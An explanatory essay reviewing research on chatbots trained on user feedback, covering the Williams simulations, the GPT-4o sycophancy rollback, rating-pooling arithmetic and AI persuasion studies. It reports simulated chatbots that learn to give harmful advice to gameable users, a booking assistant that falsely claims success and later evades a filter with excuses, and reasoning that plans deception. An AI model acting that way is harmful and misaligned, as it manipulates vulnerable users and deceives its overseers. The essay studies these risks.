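Developers normally test a chatbot for bad behaviour before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether the chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when it is told that the user believes a certain answer. Another checks whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution become kinder when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the chatbot completes 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each.

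Even the chatbots trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference from the original. This is probably because the test questions contained nothing to suggest a gameable user, so the chatbot gave its ordinary replies.

In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers guessed that adding the notes about a gameable user to every test question would make the scores much worse. The guess is plausible, but a tester would have to know which notes to add. That might be easy when the cue is gullibility, but a tester wouldn't think to repeat a sycophancy test for people who like red.

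Tests of other kinds of manipulation also poorly predict behaviour in situations they don't cover. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six advanced language models on 13,590 scenarios across six environments, from negotiations to longer workflows. In each environment, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated people. The rankings were almost unrelated across environments, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The experiment varied the instructions, incentives and difficulty of the task and did not study the targeting of particular users, but it gives a separate reason not to take a good score in one setting as evidence of good behaviour in another.

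The chatbot's written reasoning contained more clues than the test scores did, though not always clear ones. The researchers asked the chatbot trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write out its reasoning privately before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, but quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed good. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The chatbot still failed to advise against it in 19 of 20 attempts, and in some of its reasoning it dismissed the doctors as wrong. It rarely stated a harmful motive without claiming to help the user. A monitor that searched only for such motives would therefore have missed most of the harmful replies, while one that searched for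 plans to manipulate might have caught many of them. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers tried two ways of preventing harmful behaviour during training. The first was to mix in examples from existing safety datasets. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, however, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that it was safer.

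The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked consistently. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful. Williams and colleagues explain that the remaining conversations still rewarded mildly encouraging replies over neutral ones, and the chatbot became more encouraging than any example it had learned from. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation.

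Filtering stopped the booking assistant from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter mostly missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding the error counted as deception.

These results suggest that checking replies before users see them may work better than checking the training data, at least when the harm is obvious. Used this way, the same filter could have blocked most of the harmful therapy replies, but not the booking assistant's excuses, which it didn't flag as harmful.

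### What the simulation assumed

The experiments show what training can do if some users are gameable, but not how many real users are. The researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulation. They don't claim that 2 per cent, or any other figure, is the real rate, only that a small minority of real people plausibly rate chatbots this way. Anyone who doubts this has no reason to worry about the therapy result, although it would be surprising if nobody gave high ratings to encouragement they would later regret.

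Some details of the simulation also made harmful replies more rewarding than they might be in practice. The rating model's instructions described therapy users as hating replies that refused to engage or felt scripted, which penalized the cautious answers that safety training tends to produce. In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions included a reminder that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The therapy users in the main experiment rated a single reply immediately, whereas a real user might relapse, regret the advice, and then give later replies a thumbs down or stop using the service.

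The models were also small. Harmful behaviour increased when the researchers trained three versions of Google's Gemma-2 as well, so a quirk of Llama is an unlikely explanation, but the largest of these has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The experiments don't show what would happen with much more capable models, which might be harder to train into harmful behaviour but might also be better at working out who they are talking to.

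Williams and colleagues didn't use real people because repeatedly releasing a chatbot and collecting ratings would have been expensive, and giving vulnerable people harmful advice would have been unethical. As the nearest human evidence, they cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human judgements can teach a language model to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. This supports the claim that real raters can be misled, but it doesn't show that a model can target the easily swayed ones, because the model misled evaluators in general. Williams and colleagues add that paid annotators are harder to target than users, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

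They also mention reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do extremely harmful things, including one case in which a man died by suicide. The best-known cases happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including one run by Chai Research. The researchers say this training could have caused the behaviour. A few cases cannot establish that, because a chatbot without such training might have replied in the same way, and people already in distress may be more drawn to companion apps.

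### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a well-documented case of how user ratings can affect a widely used chatbot. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal,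 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The episode confirms that a major developer trained on thumbs ratings from ordinary users, and that the chatbot became worse when it did. But it doesn't establish how much of the damage the ratings caused, because OpenAI made several changes at once and has called the thumbs signal only one likely contributor. It also isn't a case of targeting, since the company described a chatbot that had become more sycophantic in general, not one that had singled out a few susceptible people. If anything, this suggests that agreeable replies appeal to many raters, and that a system can gain approval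 without targeting unusual ones.

OpenAI reported that a user's stored memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. This bears on targeting because the simulated therapist used the same kind of information to recognize gameable users. An effect limited to some users' memories would be worth investigating, but OpenAI's remark is too brief to show whether anything similar happened.

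OpenAI also explained why its checks failed. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off. But in a small trial with users, the average measures, including thumbs ratings, suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and hold back a model over such concerns even when the trial results are good.

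A trial of this kind would be even less likely to detect harm to a small group. Suppose an update changes replies only for the most gameable 2 per cent of users, and raises the share of their replies that get a thumbs up from 50 to 90 per cent. The overall share would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a slight improvement. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers also inspect suspicious replies from the training conversations, because those conversations contain whatever cues the chatbot has learned to use.

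## The view that pooling ratings protects against the few

The simulated therapist could target gameable users because it had information about the person who would rate its reply. A model trained with paid annotators usually has no information about which of perhaps thousands of them will judge its reply, and the developer pools their judgements into a single reward. As Williams and colleagues accept, only tricks that work on average across all the annotators raise such a model's reward.

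Pooling also preserves the preferences that raters share. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats each person's reward for a sequence of actions as the sum of their own tastes and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. It proves that if everybody consistently prefers safe sequences, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd will score them higher than unsafe ones. Gameable raters violate that assumption because they sometimes reward the unsafe option. The outcome then depends on how many gameable raters there are, how much they like the harmful replies and how much everybody else dislikes those replies.

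### When a bad answer pays

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of raters are gameable, and that a bad answer scores 5 points more than a good one with a gameable rater and 1 point less with anybody else. If a model gives everyone the bad answer, the gameable raters raise the average rating by 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 points and the others lower it by 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 points. The average falls by 0.88 points, so training discards the bad answer.

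Now suppose the model has some idea of who is rating. Let p be the chance that the rater of a particular reply is gameable. The bad answer changes the expected rating by

5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1

which is positive only when p is greater than 1 in 6. The model therefore doesn't need to be sure that a rater is gameable. It can be wrong about four raters out of five and still come out ahead, because one success is worth five failures.

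To raise the chance that a rater is gameable from 2 per cent to 1 in 6, a cue must still be about ten times as common among gameable raters as among the rest. By Bayes's rule, the cue multiplies the odds that a rater is gameable by this ratio, and those odds must rise from 1:49 to 1:5 (49 / 5 = 9.8).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters are gameable, and 12 of those 20 show a certain cue. If 39 of the other 980 also show it, the cue is 15 times as common among the gameable raters. Giving the bad answer to everyone with the cue then gains 60 points from the gameable raters and loses 39 from the others. If 98 of the others show the cue, it is only six times as common among the gameable raters, and the same tactic gains 60 points but loses 98.

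When gameable and other users opened with identical messages, the simulated chatbot was less than four times as likely to behave harmfully with gameable users as with the rest. This was well short of this threshold, so harmful behaviour would not raise its average rating here if only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

The protection also depends on how much the other raters dislike the bad answer. If they score it only 0.1 points lower, they take away 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 points, slightly less than the 0.10 that the gameable raters add. The bad answer then gets a higher average rating even when the model gives it to everyone, without using any cue. Pooling is therefore good at stopping harm that most raters notice, such as advice to take methamphetamine, but much weaker against a slightly misleading answer that most raters score about the same as an honest one.

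### Ways of combining ratings

The example so far has averaged scores, but developers often ask raters to choose between two answers instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe the usual practice as combining several people's choices, for instance by majority vote, and training one reward model on the result.

When a panel of three raters decides by majority vote, the bad answer wins only if at least two of them are gameable. If 2 per cent of raters are gameable and panels are drawn at random, this happens in about 0.12 per cent of panels (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). Averaging the same panel's scores protects much less well, because an average counts how strongly each rater prefers an answer, while a vote doesn't. One gameable rater adds 5 points and the other two take away 1 each, so the bad answer wins if even one rater is gameable, which happens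 in about 5.9 per cent of panels.

Panels are expensive, so a developer may instead have one person judge each item and train a shared reward model on everyone's choices. The reward model then does the pooling. Under the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 2 per cent of raters are gameable and always choose the bad answer, and the others never do, the bad answer's reward settles about 3.9 below the good answer's. But the reward model takes the conversation as input, so it can learn that raters who write in a certain way choose differently. The bad answer gets the higher reward in those conversations once more than half of their raters are gameable. That requires the way of writing to be more than 49 times as common among gameable raters as among the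 others.

Training a separate reward model for each user removes the protection that pooling gives. A gameable user's reward model favours the bad answer, and nobody else's ratings count against it. The system doesn't have to identify her, because the developer has already matched her to her own reward model.

| Way of combining ratings | Bad answer given to everyone | What makes targeting pay |
|---|---|---|
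| Mean score | Lowers the average by 0.88 points | A cue about 10 times as common among gameable raters |
| Majority of three random raters | Wins about 0.12 per cent of panels | A cue that at least two of the three are gameable |
| One rater per item, shared reward model | Wins 2 per cent of comparisons | A cue about 49 times as common among gameable raters |
| Separate reward for each user | Gains 5 points with each gameable user | Nothing further, since each reward belongs to a known person |

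These figures all assume that many raters judge the same kind of reply. If only one person ever raises a subject, her ratings are the whole pool. Systems that learn from public votes do face this danger. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user, with only prompts and votes, could lastingly change how a shared model behaves towards everyone.

Majority voting is the strongest protection in the table but the hardest to apply to an ordinary chatbot. Only the user sees her conversation, so a thumbs up is one person's rating. To get a majority vote, the developer would have to show the conversation to strangers.

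### What gives the rater away

A rater is no longer anonymous when she also talks to the model. Williams and colleagues call this the main exception for paid annotators, and cite data that Anthropic collected in 2022 as an example. An annotator who writes her own messages reveals her opinions, style and what she hopes to hear before she rates anything.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such raters reward agreement, using three sets of human choices. The first is the Anthropic data, known as HH-RLHF. The second is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public submit their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. The third, Community Alignment, holds the choices of annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong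 challenge to explicit validation. The team then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

The overall margins for agreement were small, at 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was a tie. This supports pooling, since the average rater seems to have only a mild preference for agreement, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. The exception was moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People voting on replies to their own prompts may want support more than annotators working for a study do. But the three collections also differ in their raters, questions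 and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

A message's tone may help a model identify people who reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validating answers was stronger in conversations where the user showed little openness to disagreement. In a separate test, they gave 14 models messages containing doubtful claims. The models wrongly agreed in 34.2 per cent of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14.0 per cent of replies to users who seemed open to it. The team didn't train a model on the human choices, so they can't say whether one of these patterns causes the other.

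Subject matter is a less reliable cue. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Stored information about the user is probably the strongest cue. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

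Studies of memory systems have found similar results. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), five models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply read the earlier chat, and extracting memories from conversations accounted for much of the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was poor at building profiles.

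None of these experiments trained a model on ratings from the people whose profiles it saw, and the profiles in the test of 14 models were synthetic. The experiments show that models adjust how much they agree based on personal information. They don't show that the models had learned to seek out gameable raters. But a developer who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users with stored memories provides both a description of the rater and her verdict, which are the two things targeting requires.

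### Reward models that restore the rater's identity

Some researchers want to stop pooling ratings because an average of everyone's preferences may suit no one. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward signal serves a hypothetical average user and hides real differences in values. Existing reward models seem to miss these differences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict individual users' choices, found that the best current models fall well short of near-perfect prediction.

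Pooling protects against the manipulation of a few people because the majority outvotes them, but the majority also outvotes people who simply have unusual tastes. Dong and colleagues studied eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority's choice only 33 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled choices failed to capture that user's preferences, while a model trained on that user's choices alone succeeded.

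How much a system could gain by knowing the rater depends on how much of her behaviour is predictable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used a cautious form of personalization that corrects for how each person uses a rating scale. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people in 75 countries, and included 1,394 raters who scored replies from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores to everything, and others use only the middle of the scale. For each rater j, Raj fitted a straight line from the shared reward to her own scores:

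score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ

He then pulled each rater's line towards the average line, moving it further when the rater's own line was less certain, such as when they had given few ratings. This reduced the typical prediction error by 8.58 per cent, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

The correction offers little help with targeting. It is a rising straight line, which keeps answers in the same order, so the model correctly predicted which of two answers a rater prefers 68.3 per cent of the time with or without it. The correction did improve the predicted size of the preference, mostly for a minority of raters with unusual scoring habits. Raj also found that personal traits were poor substitutes for the rater's identity. He checked age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and only gender was reliably linked to how generously people scored. It explained 1.8 per cent of the variation.

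Personal rewards could instead capture differences in what people prefer, but Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found almost no such differences. Their method splits each user's reward into a part that everybody shares and a personal part. They fitted it to 200 users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Deleting the personal parts changed accuracy on new comparisons by 0.07 percentage points, well within chance variation. On PRISM, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than a stranger's did. The method can detect strong individual preferences, at least in artificial data, where a user's own reward was about 40 points more accurate than somebody else's.

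This result is reassuring about typical raters, but not about a small minority. Suppose 2 per cent of 200 users were gameable, and personal rewards improved predictions by 10 points for those four and not at all for the other 196. The average would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the chance variation in the experiment. The people whose ratings matter most for targeting could therefore be in the experiment without noticeably changing the average.

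Researchers who build personal rewards acknowledge the danger. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes one such method, warns that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback is easier to exploit, and suggests combining it with a shared safety model. Gârbacea concedes that personalization could lead to psychological manipulation and proposes keeping universal safety limits in place. Without such limits, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained to judge safety and reasoning well, and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 per cent with two sets of simulated users who disagreed strongly, but barely changed with five real annotators who largely agreed about summaries of Reddit posts.

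A shared safety check would not catch everything. The filter that Williams and colleagues used, for example, missed the booking assistant's excuses. The researchers expect that giving each user her own version of the model would make the targeting problem worse, because the model would no longer have to work out from cues who it was talking to.

### Mistakes that most raters share

Pooling ratings protects against errors that few raters make, but it makes an error more likely when most raters share it. If 60 per cent of raters fall for a bad answer, a majority of three falls for it 65 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does so more often. A model can exploit such an error without any information about the rater, because most raters make it.

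The best-known experiment on shared errors is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on human ratings. The team trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar answers and another trained on the pooled votes of Chatbot Arena users. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest automatic tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

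Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The team recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. It paid them more for correct judgements. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions that both versions got wrong, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the first reward model, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the Chatbot Arena one. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

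The trained models had become better at appearing correct. The question-answering model invented statistics and gave consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the earlier version had often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote hard-to-follow code that passed the evaluators' own tests but contained errors.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few susceptible evaluators had caused the result, and found that most evaluators were affected. Error rates rose for 71 per cent of them with the first reward model, 76 per cent with the Chatbot Arena model and 90 per cent in programming, though only ten people judged programs. A panel would have made matters worse. If three evaluators had judged each answer independently at the average rates for the first reward model, the majority would have accepted 37 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 72 per cent after.

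Later work has cast doubt on how the models came to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (also a co-author of the study of simulated users) re-examined the original study's code. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages at all. A model trained this way could still learn to sound convincing, even though it couldn't learn to answer correctly.

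Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen replied that the full passages had been withheld deliberately, because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the published paper doesn't mention the choice.

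The human results still measure how persuasive those particular models were. They are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, since a competent developer would normally let the reward model see the passage. The experiment illustrates only that when no grader can check an answer, training favours whatever sounds most plausible, however many graders there are. The simulated booking assistant learned to lie for the same reason. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and say it has already caused problems in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

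Working conditions can also cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit ratings for changes in the same person's judgement during annotation. If long shifts made most annotators favour confident answers, for example, adding more tired annotators wouldn't correct the bias, and the reward model might learn it.

When an AI judge replaces human raters, one judge with one set of instructions may grade everything, with no other raters to outvote it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 attractive qualities, chosen because judges seemed likely to confuse them with agreement. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The team then trained a small model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions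 that favoured the opposite quality. Training for the attractive quality produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, by 2.95 points on average. The increase is modest, and the team chose the qualities to produce it.

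## Does trust in AI predict who is persuaded?

Targeting is worthwhile only when a system can tell which people are easy to sway, and trust in AI would be a convenient sign because people reveal it in how they use a chatbot. Someone who asks it to decide for her, or who accepts its answers without asking for sources, reveals more about her trust than about her income or education. Trust might also make the same people easy to persuade and easy to mislead as raters. A person who believes a chatbot about housing policy may also believe its claim that a booking went through.

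However, a cue that many people share is of limited use for targeting. Suppose half of all raters trust AI highly. Even if every gameable rater did, high trust would be only about twice as common among gameable raters as among the rest. In the earlier example with averaged scores, targeting was worthwhile only when a cue was about ten times as common among gameable raters. Trust could therefore identify a small group of gameable raters only if it strongly predicted persuasion and the relevant degree of trust were rare.

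### Trust and age in the election experiments

Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for one of them, and then rated their preference again. In the American experiment, the AI focused on either the candidates' policies or their personalities. In Canada and Poland, it discussed the policy issue that the participant had picked as most important.

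In the United States, people who had talked to the opposing chatbots ended 2.9 points apart (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap was 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). These effects are larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, a 10-point gap means each moved people by about 5 points. Telling the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence narrowed the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. The gap was widest, at 22.7 points, among 193 people without extreme views in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs.

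The team then used causal forests to look for the people who had moved most in the Canadian and Polish data. They ranked traits by how often the forest split people on each one, giving more weight to earlier splits. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first among 19 traits, and effects were larger for people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age ranked first among 18 traits, which also included trust in AI, and effects were smaller for older people.

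The ranking doesn't show that trust matters much, since one of the 19 traits had to come first. It also favours traits with many possible values, because a forest can split on age in far more places than on gender. The analysis was also exploratory, as the team planned its main comparisons in advance but not this search.

The sample size limits how precisely the study could measure the role of trust. The ordinary Canadian condition, which supplied the data for the forest, had 766 participants, and its 10-point effect has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the team had simply compared the more trusting half of these people with the less trusting half, the difference between the two effects would have had a standard error of about 2.6 points. It would have had to be about 5 points to reach conventional significance, for example 12.5 against 7.5, and even then the less trusting half would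 have been fairly easy to persuade. The forest's estimates are probably less certain than this simple comparison would have been, because the team calculated them on a held-out part of the sample.

The Canadian and Polish results may also conflict less than they appear to. If younger people tend to trust AI more, a forest that splits people by age captures some of the difference that trust makes, so two forests could rank age and trust in opposite orders by chance. The effects also varied with the policy issue participants had picked, which neither forest included as a trait. If people who trust AI tended to pick issues on which the chatbots happened to argue well, trust would look important even if it had no effect itself.

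### Four weekly chats in Italy

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, studied trust over repeated conversations in a project called Talk2AI. In spring 2025, they invited 2,545 people, a representative sample of Italian adults aged 18 to 69. Their analysis covers 770 of them, who each had four weekly conversations with the same chatbot on the same topic. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

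Before each conversation, participants answered eight questions about their trust in language models, along with questions about their personality and thinking habits. They wrote at least 50 words about their view of the topic, then exchanged ten messages with the chatbot. In the first three rounds, the website offered them ready-made challenges, such as asking whether the chatbot was sure. Afterwards, participants used sliders to rate how convinced they remained of their initial view, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the chatbot seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

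Participants' answers mostly changed little from week to week. People who began highly convinced of their view seldom became much less convinced. Participants' reports of opinion change varied more, and trust in language models was the strongest predictor of those reports. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

Age had little to do with reported opinion change in Italy, although it ranked first in the Polish forest. Older Italians did report firmer convictions, which fits the smaller effects on older Poles. They also found the chatbots more human. People who scored higher on openness, which the questionnaire measured by asking about creative interests, also reported firmer convictions. How the chatbots argued mattered less than these traits. An automatic classifier found logical fallacies in 17 per cent of participants'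 messages and 14.5 per cent of the chatbots', but the number of fallacies was a weak predictor of who reported changing their mind.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in reported opinion change into three parts:

reported change = measured traits and conversation features + personal baseline + remainder

The measured factors, including trust, personality, age, education, topic, chatbot and the emotional tone of the messages, explained 17 per cent of the variation in reported change. Adding the personal baseline, which captures whether someone consistently reports more or less change than her measured traits would suggest, raised the explained share to 55 per cent. About 38 per cent of the variation therefore comes from stable differences between people that the measured traits don't explain, and the remaining 45 per cent from other differences between weeks.

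These shares allow a rough estimate of how well trust could guide targeting. An explained share of 17 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between the model's predictions and people's reports. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of people with the highest predictions would include about 38 per cent of the most susceptible 2 per cent and about 9 per cent of everybody else. A high prediction would then be about four times as common among the most susceptible people, well short of ten times. A system could reach a ratio of ten by acting only on the highest half per cent of predictions, but it would find only about 4 per cent of the most susceptible people. Trust alone would do worse, because it is only one of the model's dozens of predictors. The estimate would be too low if the most susceptible people formed a distinct group that shared an unusual trait.

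A person's baseline might be more useful to a system than her trust in AI for identifying whether she is easy to persuade. If the baseline reflects real susceptibility, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could learn this from how she responded before, without measuring any trait. But the baseline may also reflect how people use a slider. Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and someone who always puts the slider in the middle has a stable baseline even if the chatbot changes her opinions.

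Carrillo and colleagues also used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts people's answers, whereas a causal forest estimates the effect of a treatment. The random forest explained 34 per cent of the variation in reported opinion change. Its predictions typically missed by about 25 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average every time. With 34 per cent of the variation explained, the ratio in the targeting example would rise from four to about six.

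Even this figure may be too high. Each participant contributed four conversations, and the researchers do not mention keeping these together when they split the data into training and test sets. If one person's conversations were in both sets, the forest could identify that person by their combination of traits and base its prediction on their answers from other weeks, not just on their traits.

### Whether only susceptible people moved

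The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that language models can persuade "only" psychologically susceptible people. The experiment can't support this claim because every participant talked to an AI, and random assignment decided only which of four chatbots they used. Four weeks of writing about climate change might shift someone's views without any chatbot, and the experiment had no comparison group to measure that shift.

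To justify the word "only", the researchers would have to show that people with little trust in AI were not persuaded. Their models show that reported change rises with trust, but that doesn't mean it is zero among the least trusting.

Relying on people's own reports is a particular problem when studying trust. The researchers asked participants how much the conversation had changed their views, and someone who trusts chatbots may be more willing to credit one with changing their mind. Some people also tend to answer any question favourably, which would raise both their trust scores and their reports of change. This could explain why agreeable people reported more change at least as well as real persuasion could. Carrillo and colleagues accept that the answers reflect a sense of having been influenced more than a lasting change of belief. For the imaginary donation, the measured traits and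 conversation features explained only 5.5 per cent of the variation.

The conversations may also have influenced participants' trust. Participants answered the trust questions before every session, so from the second week onwards they had already talked to the same chatbot at least once.

The 770 participants also do not represent the 2,545 people the researchers invited. Only 814 people, or 32 per cent, completed all four weeks, and quality checks removed 44 of them. Some of the others probably never started. People who distrust AI had less reason to spend a month talking to it, so the study may include few of the resistant people its title describes. Their absence could weaken or strengthen the link between trust and reported change, depending on how they would have answered.

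Talk2AI is therefore good evidence that people who trust language models are more likely to say that a language model influenced them. Only experiments that measure opinions or decisions directly can show whether a language model actually changed them.

### Decisions about money and hotels

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, observed what people decided to do. They recruited 313 adults living in the United States and analysed data from 274, excluding the rest mostly for failing an attention check. About half of the 274 took a 15-minute interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no particular cause, or choose certain hotels when booking a stay in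 New York. No real money changed hands.

The tutorial reduced persuasion, with 48 per cent of the tutorial group doing what the chatbot wanted, compared with 59 per cent of the video group. Participants' trust in AI, rated just before they met the chatbot, did not predict their decisions (standardized coefficient 0.04, p = 0.62), and neither did their self-rated AI literacy (−0.04, p = 0.72). The clearest predictor among the background traits was experience of persuading others, for example in sales or negotiation. People with more of this experience were more likely to comply.

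This is weak evidence against trust as a predictor, because the study was small. A related analysis used the trust people reported at the very start. Each additional point on the seven-point trust scale went with 18 per cent higher odds of complying (95 per cent confidence interval from 6 per cent lower to 48 per cent higher). For two people who differ by two points, the interval runs from slightly lower odds for the more trusting person to more than double. The results are therefore consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The study also measured trust with a single question, which is less reliable than the eight questions used in Italy and would tend to make any relationship look weaker.

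Fan and colleagues also measured compliance, which is different from persuasion. Every participant met a persuader, so the study can't show how many would have donated or chosen the same hotel without one. In the video group, most people who agreed to donate gave a personal reason, such as wanting to help children. If many of them would have donated anyway, trust could strongly affect how much the chatbot persuaded people but barely predict who donated.

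### Knowledge of AI and experience of AI

A chatbot may have data on how often someone uses it, but not her answers to a trust questionnaire. *Personalized to Persuade*, a study of warmth and tailoring in chatbots, found that frequent AI users reported more trust in AI. But Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, found that experienced users were persuaded less.

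Xi and colleagues had 813 people in China talk to a chatbot based on DeepSeek about genetically modified foods. They were mostly young, and 94 per cent had some college education. Their attitudes rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. As in Talk2AI, everyone talked to an AI, so the rise is a before-and-after change and not an average effect. The researchers measured trust in scientists but not trust in AI. They also asked people to rate their understanding of AI and their experience using it.

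Attitudes rose 0.25 points less for each additional point of AI experience. Knowledge of AI had no clear relationship with the change in the full sample. But among the 556 people who saw genetically modified foods as risky, attitudes rose 0.17 points more for each additional point of knowledge and 0.22 points less for each additional point of experience. Neither relationship was significant among the other 257 people.

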